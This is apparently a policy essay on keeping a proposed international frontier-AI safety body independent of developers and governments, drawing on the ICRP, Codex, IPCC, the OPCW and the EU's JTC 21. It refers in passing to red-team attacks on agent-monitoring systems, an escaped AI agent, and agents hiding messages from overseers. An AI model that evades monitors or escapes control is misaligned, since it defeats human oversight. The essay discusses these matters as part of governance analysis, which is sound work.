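The ICRP's experience is a warning about industry money. A parliamentary inquiry into the Fukushima nuclear accident mentioned, in one sentence of a 600-page report, that Japan's nuclear operators had paid for members to travel to ICRP meetings. Associated Press' *AP Exclusive* (2012) then reported that the Federation of Electric Power Companies had supplied the money through another radiation organisation, and that the industry had also covered the costs of overseas members who visited Japan. Ohtsura Niwa, the only Japanese member of the Main Commission, acknowledged the payments but denied that they influenced his science. He said he had also spent his own money on ICRP projects. The article includes no comment from the ICRP on the payments.

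The inquiry had found that the utilities had lobbied the ICRP's Japanese members for lenient standards since at least 2007. In the Federation's internal records, officials rejoiced that their views appeared in the Japanese members' statements. The ICRP still kept the linear no-threshold model, which one Japanese member, Kazuo Sakai, openly wanted to debunk. The utilities' influence was probably more useful in Japan. Some of Japan's eight ICRP members thought low doses were harmless or nearly so, and ICRP members sat on the government panels that set radiation policy after the accident. A company that cannot sway an international commission may still benefit from friendly relations with the few members who advise its own government.

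The ICRP's rule on donations does not cover such payments. An AI body could prevent them by paying for all its members' travel and forbidding them to accept it from anyone else. If forty members each made four trips a year at $3,000 a trip, travel would cost $480,000 a year. That is more than half the ICRP's annual income, which helps to explain why it let others pay, but it would be a minor expense for a well-funded body.

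METR already has fairly strict rules about money. It tells donors that it cannot accept gifts made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction. Its founder, Beth Barnes, wrote in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes* that METR had not accepted payment from frontier laboratories for running evaluations. Developers do give it free use of their models for evaluations and general research. METR raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, so it could probably afford to pay for ordinary use, but it cannot buy access to an unreleased model because no developer sells that.

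Other evaluators have closer commercial ties. Anthropic named the consultancy Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and is paying it directly, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. The two companies have also run a joint business group under a partnership they announced in December 2025. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that nobody should do this work for a laboratory while doing other significant business with it. Accenture is much too large to depend on Anthropic's fees, but its managers have a profitable relationship to protect. That relationship is in tension with the criteria in Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), which rule out evaluators that hold its shares or depend on it financially or operationally. Anthropic accepts that standards for funding are unsettled, and is discussing pilots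 with non-profits that would use their own money.

Goodfire is perhaps the least independent of OpenAI's four evaluators. The main readers of its work will be OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks much like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Although the refusal is to Goodfire's credit, its owners still have some reason to avoid offending a company that might make another offer.

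Donations do not fully solve the problem either. Many donors to AI safety groups believe frontier AI is very dangerous, so an organisation that relies on them might be reluctant to report that a model is safe. Donors can also lose interest, but a standard needs maintenance every year.

### A levy in place of donations

A compulsory levy would give the body a steady income that no developer or donor could withdraw. At a rate of 0.1%, a developer with annual revenue of $65 billion would pay $65 million. One with revenue just above the Illinois threshold of $500 million would pay about $500,000.

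The first sum would be about seventy times the ICRP's income of £690,000 and several times the budget of the IPCC, which relies on unpaid authors and spends very roughly $10 million a year. Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests models itself, costs roughly £66 million a year, or almost $90 million. So a commission that only reviewed published research could operate with a tiny levy or none, while one with its own testing staff would need contributions from several large developers.

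A levy on developers' revenue would give the body a financial interest in the industry's sales. Under a 0.1% levy, if a strict standard delayed a model and cost a developer a tenth of its $65 billion revenue, the body would lose $6.5 million. Legislators could avoid this by fixing the body's budget first and then dividing it among developers in proportion to their revenue. If the budget were $100 million and three developers had revenues of $65 billion, $25 billion and $10 billion, they would pay $65 million, $25 million and $10 million. They would still owe the same amounts if all their revenues fell by a tenth.

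Since 1992 drug companies have paid the US Food and Drug Administration fees that now cover well over half the cost of reviewing their products. The fees let the agency hire more reviewers and decide faster, but Congress has to renew them every five years, after the agency negotiates the terms with the industry. Critics think this gives companies too much say over the agency's priorities. To avoid this risk, an AI levy should continue until legislators repeal it, and the companies that pay should have no role in setting the body's targets.

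### Who sits in the room

The scientists who assess food risks for the Codex serve as individuals, but company employees can sit in the national delegations that adopt the standards. Critics have long objected to industry's role. Avery, Drake and Lang's *Cracking the Codex* (1993) found that about a quarter of participants at meetings between 1989 and 1991 came from industry, and about 1% from public-interest groups.

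Later counts of individual committees are no lower. In 2019 industry supplied more than 40% of participants at the nutrition committee and a third at the food-labelling committee, according to *What You Don’t Know About the Codex Can Hurt You*. These figures combine company staff in national delegations with industry observers, who cannot vote. Each delegation has one vote, so the figures don't measure industry's share of the votes. But *The Politics of Regulating Foods for Infants and Young Children* notes that any member of a delegation may be able to cast the country's vote when standing in for its usual representative.

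Government officials still outnumber everyone else in the delegations. *Understanding the Politics of Food Regulation and Public Health* reports that officials from health ministries made up 13.5% of delegates to the labelling committee from 2016 to 2023, and those from other ministries, such as agriculture and trade, made up 59.8%. Many of the remaining delegates represented industry. Companies can also influence a country's position before its delegates leave home, and counting the people at a meeting would not capture that influence.

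There is a similar dispute in AI over JTC 21, the committee that writes Europe's harmonised AI standards. The committee does not publish a list of its members, so the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory searched LinkedIn and other public sources for people who said they belonged, or whom others described as involved. Its report *Bias baked in* (2025) identified 143 people. Of these, 55% worked for corporations (54) or consultancies (24), while 23 came from universities and think tanks and 13 from civil society.

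At the time, the European Commission acknowledged that industry had the majority. But in February 2026 it told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts, citing a questionnaire from March 2025. The membership may have changed in the meantime. Some consultants may also have described themselves as independents, although the watchdog counted consultancies as industry.

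Neither count is complete. The Commission told Corporate Europe Observatory that more than 200 experts were involved. If the total was exactly 200 and all 78 identified industry members and consultants were among them, their share could have been anywhere from 39% to 68%, depending on who the 57 unidentified experts were. A published list would settle the matter. These standards mostly concern high-risk uses of AI, such as in hiring, and not frontier models, but a European standard for frontier AI would probably go through the same kind of committee.

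A multinational with offices in several countries can join the national standards body in each. One veteran told the watchdog that people from seven countries had voiced very similar views before it became clear that "they all have the same line manager". JTC 21's chair, Sebastian Hallensleben, accepted that large corporations usually have more resources than non-profit participants, even when the non-profits do all they can. The committee's parent organisations say they have made unusual efforts to inform the public, including a website and a newsletter on inclusiveness.

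In an April 2026 letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, the European Ombudsman wrote that important issues still remained, especially the secrecy of JTC 21's minutes and membership. She asked for a meeting by mid-June. As of June, she had published no outcome.

### Ties among AI researchers

A commission of individual scientists would avoid national delegations but not industry ties. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (Bosten and Kleinberg, 2025) examined papers on natural language processing, the field behind today's chatbots, and found that about 28% had at least one author who listed an industry affiliation. In 2024 the share was more than a third. Direct funding is less common. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) found that large technology companies funded 10%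 of papers at top AI conferences between 2018 and 2022.

Bosten and Kleinberg treat any industry author as a conflict of interest. This definition is broad, since a company employee can write an honest paper about grammar. Stated affiliations also miss some industry ties, because a professor who has a company grant or who left an AI lab last year would appear as a pure academic.

Research on social media suggests how often industry ties can go undisclosed. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (2026) compared the ties disclosed in high-profile papers with public data on their authors' jobs, collaborations and funding. It found disclosable ties for 49% of the papers, but readers could identify a tie from only 20% of the papers, so about 29% had a tie that the paper did not reveal. It found no clear sign that disclosure had improved over time. AI researchers may be more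 candid, but they also have more opportunities to work for the companies they study.

An AI body should not rely on its members to remember every tie to developers. Its staff could check each declaration against grants, company announcements and the member's publications, then publish the result online. The UN Panel does not publish its members' disclosures, but the European Medicines Agency, an example given by Tucker and colleagues, shows that publication is practical.

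Cooling-off periods are a common way to keep people from moving straight from a company to a body that judges it, or back again. The rules for embedded evaluators outlined in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* include them. In a field that changes so quickly, though, an engineer who had to wait two years before joining a scientific body would arrive with knowledge of models that nobody used any more.

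The rules on shares should be stricter. A former employee who still held $5 million of a developer's stock would lose $250,000 if a new standard cut its value by 5%, no matter how long ago they left. A blind trust would not help while the member knew that it held the shares. A reasonable rule would require voting members to sell their shares first and then complete only a short cooling-off period. The rule would also need to cover directorships, including unpaid ones like the OpenAI Foundation seat held by one of the candidates to advise SAFA.

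### Who writes the first draft

A company can get much of what it wants before members vote. Kris Shrishak, a longtime participant in European standard-setting, told Corporate Europe Observatory that drafting often starts with a blank page and an open call for contributions. Companies that already have an internal policy can submit it and "set the frame". Others then propose amendments to a text that already suits the companies that wrote it.

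A dispute over quality management, for example, held up JTC 21's work for more than a year. Supporters of an existing international standard, ISO/IEC 42001, wanted JTC 21 to use it for the AI Act. A Microsoft employee had edited that standard and was also JTC 21's editor for quality management. The Commission ruled the standard unsuitable because it dealt with risk to the organisation, whereas the AI Act is concerned with risk to people's health, safety and rights.

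The difference would matter a great deal for frontier AI. Suppose a developer's agent could shut down a hospital's computers. If a standard covered only risks to the developer, the company could weigh the cost of a better safeguard against likely lawsuits and lost customers, and might decide the safeguard was too expensive. If the standard covered risks to the public, the company would also have to count the harm to patients, even though both versions could require a "thorough risk assessment" in the same words.

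Developers also set the agenda by deciding what an evaluator may study. METR can choose its own priorities at OpenAI, but only within OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for doing tasks well. OpenAI acknowledged that this scope is narrower than METR had proposed. The largest run is a sensible place to start because it may well carry the greatest risk, but if a smaller run produced another escaped agent, METR could miss it even if its work were excellent.

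The best remedy is for the body's own staff to write the first draft and choose the questions for evaluators. Developers could comment, as companies do on ICRP drafts, and the body could publish every comment with the commenter's name. Legislators could also leave less for the drafters to decide. *Standardised bias?* describes how the AI Act left complex questions of value to standards bodies, which arguably lack the legitimacy to settle them alone. If elected legislators had already decided how much risk was acceptable, a company that supplied the first draft would have fewer chances to make that decision itself.

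In-house testers would help for a similar reason. The outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face breach had six days at OpenAI over three visits. According to Mother Jones, they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they considered significantly worse than human researchers'. A permanent team could follow one problem for months and decide for itself when to stop. A hundred technical staff at an average cost of $400,000 would take $40 million of the $65 million from the example levy, leaving $25 million for computing and everything else. Even at that cost, the largest laboratories could outbid the body for people they particularly wanted.

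### Would strict rules exclude the experts?

All these rules could leave the body with members who are independent but do not know enough. In its complaint to the Ombudsman, Corporate Europe Observatory suggested that JTC 21 follow rules like those for the Commission's own expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. The Commission told the Ombudsman that such a rule would shut out companies that provide AI systems and deprive the process of "much needed technical industry expertise".

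The argument is even stronger for frontier AI. Few people outside the largest laboratories have trained a frontier model or watched thousands of agents run at once. A committee without this experience might require a shutdown procedure that can't work, or overlook a simple way for agents to hide messages. Developers would then have good reason to ignore the committee.

People can contribute expertise without having a vote. The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization, assesses whether substances cause cancer. When it needs an expert who has a conflict of interest, it can invite that person as a specialist who attends the meeting and shares what they know, but does not draft the text interpreting the cancer data or take part in the final evaluation. Similarly, an AI body could hear a Google engineer explain why a ten-minute shutdown limit was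 impractical, question the engineer, and decide after the engineer had left. It should also publish the advice so that engineers at rival companies could point out mistakes.

There are probably enough qualified people outside industry to fill the voting seats. Nearly two-thirds of the language-processing papers from 2024 had no author from industry, and a commission the size of the ICRP's needs only thirteen members. Some could come from government institutes or non-profit evaluators, and others could be former laboratory staff who have sold their shares. Miles Brundage, for example, led policy research at OpenAI and now runs AVERI, a group that promotes independent auditing of AI companies. The objection is therefore a convincing reason to include industry experts in the discussion, but a much weaker reason to give them a vote.

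### What conduct would show

Rules on funding and membership reduce the temptation to favor developers but don't remove it. Outsiders would learn more about the body's independence from how it acted when its evidence went against a company that funded its work or controlled the access it needed.

METR has begun to build such a record. In March 2026 it reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's systems for monitoring AI agents and had found several new vulnerabilities. In October it published a similar result about OpenAI. These reports count in its favour, but a developer usually wants to know about a weakness it can fix, and may gain some credit for allowing the search. It would be more impressive if an evaluator published a finding that delayed a profitable model, or contradicted a safety claim that the developer's chief executive had just made in public.

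Favourable reports do not prove capture. If developers' safety claims were correct nine times out of ten, an honest evaluator would have a 59% chance of confirming five in a row. A body that condemned every model would not deserve much trust, since it might only be pleasing different supporters. METR concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly ahead of other models. This is useful evidence here, because a group that wanted to alarm people could have emphasised the much higher estimates that its own tests allowed.

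Other signs would be fairly easy to track. The body could publish how many redactions each developer requested, how many it disputed and how long each report waited for approval. It could also list the access requests that developers refused, with the reasons. METR disclosed two of its own security incidents in August, which is also encouraging because developers cite security as a reason to restrict what outsiders see.

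The most telling evidence of independence would be how a developer treated its evaluators in the year after a damaging report. If it gave them less access, replaced them with a friendlier firm or took longer to clear their next report, other evaluators would notice and might soften their own findings. Evaluators would have much less to fear from reporting damaging findings if the law prevented developers from retaliating in these ways.

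## Could the body stay independent of governments?

A law can stop developers from punishing an evaluator, but governments write the laws and can also pressure experts. They can choose a body's members, cut its funding, demand changes to its text, withhold information on security grounds, or withdraw from the body. The history of similar bodies only partly supports the idea that a frontier AI body could protect itself from this pressure by staying purely advisory. This would work if governments interfered mostly when a body's output had legal force, which one might expect because they can ignore advice.

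### Fights over texts with legal force

The Codex is a good test because its texts gained legal weight on a known date, when the SPS Agreement took effect in January 1995. That July, the Codex Commission adopted its growth-hormone standards by 33 votes to 29, and in 2012 it adopted the ractopamine limits by 69 to 67. *Negotiating International Food Standards* (Veggeland and Borgen, 2005) found that Codex negotiations became more politicised once the texts mattered in trade disputes.

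But governments had also fought over hormones earlier. In 1991 the Commission rejected proposed limits for several of them in a vote. Trade negotiators were already drafting the SPS Agreement, so some governments may have voted with its likely effects in mind. Europe had another reason to object, though, because it had already banned meat from treated cattle and did not want an international body to call the hormones safe.

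Most Codex standards also cause little controversy. The Commission has adopted thousands of limits on pesticide residues, usually by consensus, and they have the same legal weight as the limits on ractopamine. Few voters care about the residue limit for a fungicide on lettuce, whereas the ractopamine limits applied to a drug that many consumers distrusted and affected large meat exports.

Legal force mattered more in accounting. In 2008 the international accounting board that Gadinis recommends as a model gave way to European governments. Its rules required banks to value assets held for trading at market prices, which were collapsing after Lehman Brothers failed. If a bank's bonds had fallen from €100 million to €70 million, it had to report the €30 million loss at once. American rules let banks move such assets, in rare circumstances, into a category that was not valued at market prices,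 and European finance ministers demanded the same treatment.

On 13 October, within about a week, the board changed the rule without its usual public consultation and let banks backdate the move to 1 July. The EU put the change into law two days later. Deutsche Bank used it to avoid more than €800 million of losses that quarter.

The board's members were well paid and independent of the accounting firms, and the EU could not dismiss them. But the European Commission was prepared to remove the disputed part of the standard from EU law, which would have undermined the board's purpose of having one set of rules for everyone. European banks were legally bound by the rules, so the EU had a strong reason to make the threat. The board's American counterpart relaxed its guidance in April 2009, three weeks after members of Congress threatened to legislate.

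The Montreal Protocol is the clearest case on the other side. Its members can tighten the agreed cuts in ozone-depleting chemicals without negotiating a new treaty, and the changes bind even governments that vote against them. Governments have nevertheless agreed on these changes by consensus. Most of the chemicals had affordable substitutes, but some of the worst arguments were over methyl bromide, a pesticide that American strawberry growers could not easily replace. The cost of complying therefore seems to matter at least as much as whether the rules are legally binding.

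### Advisory bodies under attack

In April 2002, the United States helped to remove the heads of two international bodies. Only one of them, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), had legal force behind its work, since it carries out inspections under a binding treaty. Its members had unanimously re-elected its director-general, José Bustani, two years earlier. The United States accused him of mismanagement, while he blamed its hostility on his efforts to bring Iraq into the treaty. The United States paid about 22% of the budget, and other members feared it would stop paying. They dismissed him by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstentions. An international tribunal later ruled the dismissal unlawful.

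The IPCC cannot oblige anyone to do anything, but its chair, the atmospheric scientist Robert Watson, still lost his position the same month. In a 2001 memo, ExxonMobil had asked the White House whether the United States could have him replaced. The Bush administration then backed Rajendra Pachauri of India, who won by 76 votes to 49. The change of chair had little obvious effect on the science. In its next major report, in 2007, the IPCC called the warming of the climate unequivocal. Hundreds of authors write an IPCC report, so a government gains much less by replacing its chair than by replacing the chair of a commission of thirteen.

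In January 2026 President Trump ordered the United States to leave 66 international organisations, including the IPCC. His administration had already kept American officials away from an IPCC meeting in China in February 2025, and NASA had cancelled a contract for staff who supported the American co-chair of one working group.

Governments therefore attack an expert body when it threatens something they value, such as an export, a bank's accounts or a position in climate politics, whether or not its rules are legally binding. But legal force does affect how they attack. A government that must follow a rule tries to change the text, as the EU did in accounting. If the body only gives advice, the government can stop funding it or leave with few consequences. Making an AI body purely advisory would remove one reason to interfere with its text, but would also make it easier to abandon.

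### Withholding models from the British institute

Britain's AI Security Institute has even less formal power than the IPCC. It tests models that companies choose to provide and writes no rules for them. For a time, it had excellent access. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos in April 2026, the institute was the only government organisation outside the United States to receive the model for safety testing, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). It published its findings within a week.

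RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* reports that on 12 June the US government issued an export-control directive ordering Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for "any foreign national", including its own employees. Anthropic suspended access for everyone because it was too difficult to suspend it only for foreign nationals. The government later lifted some of the restrictions. If an AI commission had the ICRP's mix of nationalities, the directive would presumably have barred twelve of its thirteen members from using the models they were supposed to assess.

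The next restriction was informal. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without first giving it to the British institute, the first time a developer had kept a major model from the institute before launch. TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* relays a Financial Times report that comparable American organisations did get access. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that Anthropic had given no organisation outside the United States access to the model.

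Later that month, Politico reported that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI not to share new models with the institute until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the report, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models* says the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior American official said the White House wanted US systems to be secure before partners received the models, and that this had been its policy "with every new frontier model".

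If so, the companies did not apply the request consistently. De Zoete said in a letter quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, also in September. The companies may have interpreted the request differently, or it may have come too late for Astra. Anthropic has not explained its decision on Mythos 5.1, so the White House request is a likely but unproven cause.

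On 11 October the Telegraph reported that Washington had reversed the request. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* attributes the reversal to lobbying by Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. The White House had not responded to Reuters' request for comment, according to The Business Times' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models*. The known damage was therefore limited to one major model and a few weeks of uncertainty. But the request had no published terms or appeal procedure, and Washington could presumably make it again.

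Asking for time to protect American systems was reasonable. In December the institute reported that GPT-6.2 Astra had taken just over five hours to break through a simulated company network that its staff had spent five months building, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). A government would want to repair its own weak points before more people got hold of a model like that. But the same test is an argument for giving the institute access, because its staff saw two OpenAI models carry out original security research on their own, which they had not seen a model do before.

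A fixed deadline would satisfy both concerns. If a developer finished a model four weeks before release and the US review took one week, Britain would still have three weeks to test it. Without a deadline, Britain might not get the model until launch day, too late for its findings to change the release. The American institute's small budget makes delay more likely. The Star puts it at about $10 million this year, whereas Britain has committed £360 million, or about $480 million, to its own institute.

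The British institute had no legal power for anyone to take away. The White House was concerned that a foreign government's staff would be using a model capable of serious hacking. An advisory scientific body would need the same access to judge the same danger, and its advisory status would not make the White House any more willing to grant that access.

### The FTC and METR

Governments can also put pressure on an evaluator through ordinary legal powers. On 30 September a senior FTC official told Reuters that the agency was investigating the AI industry over potential dangers to consumers. The FTC planned to demand information and compel testimony from Anthropic, OpenAI and METR, according to the report carried by CNA as *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI*. Capelouto and Gold (2026), in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR*, called METR "a prominent safety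 watchdog".

On 14 October the FTC sent Anthropic and OpenAI demands of more than 50 pages each. Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, cites a person familiar with the investigation who said that outside AI organisations would receive demands later. On 26 October the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026) reports that the FTC also said it had sent similar demands to people at other AI companies, but did not name them. No one has publicly confirmed that METR received a demand.

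The FTC has good reasons to question METR, which helped investigate the Hugging Face breach and had unusual access to the records. METR's staff may know things that the companies would prefer not to volunteer. An evaluator that wants its findings to influence regulation has little reason to object when a regulator asks how it reached them.

The investigation might still harm METR's work. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has taken a position on one of the main questions outside investigators have been trying to answer. He said in September that the logs showed AI systems following instructions, not acting on their own. He also co-chairs President Trump's task force on AI, so he has a stake in what they find. METR's staff might word their next report more cautiously if they expected to defend each sentence under oath. Laboratory employees might tell METR less if the FTC could obtain its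 interview notes.

A non-profit can go to court over an investigation it considers abusive. Media Matters, a progressive group that criticises conservative media, did so against the FTC, claiming that a demand for information was retaliation for its work. The judges let it resist the demand for the time being, though they noted that the FTC might still prove it would have issued the demand anyway. The FTC withdrew the demand in April 2026, according to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker, after the dispute had lasted nearly a year. METR could afford such a court case, but a group of ten evaluators probably could not. Nothing published so far suggests that the FTC is retaliating against METR.

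An AI body could limit the harm by setting aside money for legal costs and telling its sources in advance which records a court could obtain. An international body might limit the harm further, since governments often grant such bodies immunity from national courts. But immunity would also make it harder to hold the body responsible for serious mistakes, so governments should restrict immunity to official work and let the body's members waive it.

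### Which safeguards block which means

Advocates of independent bodies usually suggest some combination of five safeguards. Each of them blocks only part of what a government can do.

| Safeguard | What it blocks | What a government can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Members elect their successors | Choosing friendly members | Put pressure on members it employs |
| Fixed terms | Dismissing members early, if the rules also restrict the grounds for removal | Wait for a vacancy, if it controls appointments |
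| Several funders | Using a threat to stop paying | Persuade other funders to cut their payments too |
| Publication without approval | Deleting or softening findings | Withhold the evidence behind them |
| Test sites in several countries | Suppressing results from one laboratory | Keep the model from every foreign site |

None of the five prevents a government from leaving, though having several funders makes its departure less damaging.

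Under self-election, the scientists on the IPCC's bureau might well have kept Watson. But self-election wouldn't have helped the American co-chair whose support staff lost their contract in 2025, because NASA employed her. An AI body could recruit some members from government institutes, where many of the best testers work, but most of its voting members should have employers that no single government controls.

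Bustani had a fixed term at the OPCW, but his opponents removed him with three years left. A fixed term protects someone only if the rules also limit the grounds for removal and let a court or the other members judge whether those grounds have been met. Even these rules might not protect the members of an American agency. Gadinis reads *Trump v. Slaughter* as allowing the president to dismiss almost any agency's leaders at will. An international body, or a charity like the ICRP, should be safer.

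Staggered terms would help if governments insisted on making the appointments. Suppose twelve members each served a single six-year term, with two leaving every year. A government that controlled every new appointment would have chosen only six members after three years and would not have a majority until the fourth. An American president elected on a promise to rein in the body would therefore lack a majority on it for most of a term.

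The body's independence would depend partly on how much of its budget came from any one government. With a $90 million budget and a 10% cap on each government's share, it would lose at most $9 million if one government stopped paying. If one government paid the share that the United States pays of the OPCW's budget, the body could lose almost $20 million. When the first Trump administration stopped paying the IPCC in 2017, other governments covered the gap. They could do that easily because the IPCC is cheap, but a testing laboratory would cost more.

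A levy on developers protects the body from donors but not from the legislature that imposes it. The largest developers are mostly American, so Congress could remove most of the body's income in one vote. An endowment would be more secure, but it would take $2.25 billion to produce $90 million a year at a 4% return, and a government willing to pay that much upfront would probably want a say in how the money was spent.

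The International AI Safety Report and the UN Panel already publish without government approval, and this is probably the easiest safeguard to copy. It helps less when a government controls the evidence. If the US government classified the log of an agent's escape, the body could still publish its conclusions but could not show readers the evidence for them. The body's published list of refused requests should therefore cover governments as well as developers. Officials who accept that one log has to stay secret might still be embarrassed to refuse many requests in a row.

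### Testing in more than one country

CEPA's *Britain sets AI safety standards* notes that governments do not want to rely on developers' own claims or on classified American assessments. The obvious alternative is to have several countries test the models. The Star lists institutes in Australia, Britain, Canada, China, France, India, Japan, Singapore and the United States. If Britain classified an alarming result, Japan's institute might still publish its own findings.

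The OPCW works in a similar way. Its inspectors divide each sample they collect in the field and send parts to at least two approved laboratories, often in different countries. A government that wanted a false result would have to influence all of them.

The network that detects nuclear explosions is perhaps a closer comparison, because governments host its stations and can switch them off. In August 2019, an explosion at a Russian military site killed several people and released radiation. Within days, some Russian monitoring stations stopped sending data. Russia said sharing the data was voluntary, which was true because the test-ban treaty behind the network had not come into force. The gap was obvious, and stations in other countries kept working. But radioactive particles can drift across borders to a foreign detector, whereas an unreleased model stays in its developer's data centre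 unless somebody sends it elsewhere.

Extra test sites therefore do more to protect results than to secure access to models. The White House request in September applied to new models from both companies, and the June directive would have prevented any foreign institute from testing Fable 5. A legal right of access would help more, but Britain could enforce it only for models that companies want to sell there, not for those they keep in-house.

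Each site that held a copy of a model would be another place to steal it from. If each had a 1% chance of a theft in a given year, the chance of a theft from at least one of five sites would be about 5%. It would be safer for evaluators abroad to connect to a model that stayed in its developer's data centre, but the developer or its government could cut the connection at any time. Only a copy held abroad would let testing continue after a political quarrel. For most models, remote testing still looks like the better compromise, because a stolen frontier model could do far more harm than an interrupted test.

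Oxford Martin School's *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access* describes a growing debate over whether countries should treat access to frontier models as a matter of national resilience. A scientific body should therefore not plan its work around one country's permission. It should have enough staff and computing power to test published models itself, even in a year when no developer sends it anything new.

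### What Washington and Beijing could each withhold

Independence would be hardest for a body that both the United States and China had to trust, since companies from the two countries build most frontier models. Either country could withhold unreleased models, records of how they were trained, details of failed containment, and intelligence about how criminals or foreign states use AI.

American and Chinese laboratories would not have equal access to each other's models, however. Several leading Chinese developers publish their models' weights, so an American laboratory can test those models after release without permission. The leading American models are available only through their developers, who can refuse Chinese users. Before release, each country depends entirely on what the other chooses to share. China might therefore see a rule about testing released models as one-sided, while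 American officials might worry that a rule about unreleased models would expose their companies' lead.

The tests are sensitive too. A realistic test of hacking skill contains working examples of how to break into a network, and a biological one may show which steps novices find hardest. An American official might refuse to share such a test even with a Chinese scientist they trusted, because the scientist's government could demand a copy.

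The two countries could begin by having their testers score public models using one agreed procedure, then comparing the scores. If the scores differed widely, they could look for the cause without revealing anything about their best models. Each country could then use the procedure at home on unreleased models and report the results.

Neither government could verify what the other reported about its unreleased models. A neutral site might help. Singapore, for example, has its own institute, and staff from several countries could test models there. But neither would be likely to send its most capable models to a site where its rival's citizens worked. For those models, the body would have to rely on domestic evaluators and on inspections of things that are easier to check, such as whether a test network is isolated.

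Suppose the body had three American members, three Chinese members and seven from other countries, and needed seven votes to approve a test method. Neither the United States nor China could block a method alone, but together they would have six votes and need only one more for a majority. That could be a problem if both wanted to weaken a rule, so smaller countries might reasonably ask that approval also require votes from at least four of the other seven members.

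Giving each superpower a veto might make them more willing to join, but it would also let either one block a method that embarrassed its own companies. It is probably better to refuse the veto and accept that one of them may leave. The body's work would then have to be useful enough that Washington or Beijing would regret leaving, and a tested procedure that the rival was already using might be that useful. Trump dismissed worldwide AI regulation as a "globalist scheme" in the same week as the dispute over British access, but he might find it easier to accept a manual of laboratory procedures.

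## Would governments adopt the standards, and soon enough?

Even if the US and Chinese governments both found the manual useful, it would not bind any developer until governments put it into their own rules. Most governments have followed the ICRP's advice, but often years late. The main exception is the United States, where most leading AI developers are headquartered.

### How far governments follow the ICRP

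The Council of the EU sets common radiation limits, which every member state must write into national law by a deadline. The European Commission can take a government that misses the deadline to court. The Council's limits have closely followed the ICRP's voluntary recommendations, which become compulsory in all 27 member states once the Council adopts them.

| ICRP advice | EU directive | Deadline for national law | US Nuclear Regulatory Commission |
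|---|---|---|---|
| 1990: workers' yearly average cut from 50 to 20 mSv | May 1996 | May 2000 | Kept 50 mSv |
| 2011: yearly limit for the lens of the eye cut from 150 to 20 mSv | December 2013 | February 2018 | Kept 150 mSv |

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) oversees American reactors and many other uses of radioactive material. In 1991 it based new rules on the ICRP's 1977 recommendations, which the ICRP had just replaced, and gave employers until 1994 to comply. Its staff later proposed work on a lower dose limit for workers, but the commissioners rejected the proposal in 2012. The NRC asked for comments on a lower dose limit for the eye in 2014 and dropped the proposal in 2016 because it thought the existing rules already protected people adequately.

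The United States rejected the ICRP's 20 mSv limit, but most American nuclear workers receive far less than that anyway. The NRC requires employers to keep doses as low as is reasonably achievable. This practice, which is roughly what the ICRP means by optimisation, does much to keep doses low.

That practice is now in doubt too. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to reconsider both the duty to keep reducing doses and the linear no-threshold assumption behind it. The order called the models unsound and told the NRC to consider fixed limits, which could mean that employers need do nothing more once their staff's doses are below the limit. In 2021 the NRC had refused petitions from 2015 to abandon the assumption, partly because the main scientific advisory bodies still supported it.

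Three weeks after the order, Trump dismissed one of the five commissioners, Christopher Hanson. The NRC held a public meeting on the radiation rules that July, and the order gave it until November 2026 to issue final rules. The evidence on low doses had changed little since 2021, but the administration wanted many more reactors and regarded the rules as an obstacle. An American regulator could adopt an AI standard on good scientific advice and then receive a similar order from the next president.

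The United States had the experts to judge the ICRP's advice for itself, and so did Europe when it kept its hormone ban despite the Codex. Countries that copy international standards because they lack specialists sometimes have another reason to adopt them. The IAEA, for example, requires countries that receive its help to apply its safety standards to that work. An AI body could do something similar, such as offering free use of its test laboratory to any government that adopted its standards. This might persuade Kenya or Moldova, but it would do little to persuade a government with its own laboratories.

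### Years to revise and years to adopt

The ICRP issued general recommendations in 1977, 1990 and 2007, at intervals of 13 and 17 years, and has been working towards the next set since about 2021. The IPCC takes six or seven years to complete each round of reports. Codex committees normally aim to finish a standard within five years, and an ordinary one probably takes about four. Disputed standards take longer. The Codex Commission adopted its ractopamine limits eight years after JECFA worked out how much a person could safely eat.

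Governments then take more time to adopt a standard. EU members had to apply the new eye limit almost seven years after the ICRP recommended it. If an AI standard took four years to write and seven to adopt, and work began in January 2027, it would not bind developers until January 2038.

Some of the delay is useful. Hospitals needed time to buy eye dosemeters and retrain staff, and governments needed time to find out what the limit would cost. A frontier AI standard would apply to perhaps a dozen companies, which could change their software in weeks, so there is less reason to wait. But regulators would still need to hire people who could check compliance.

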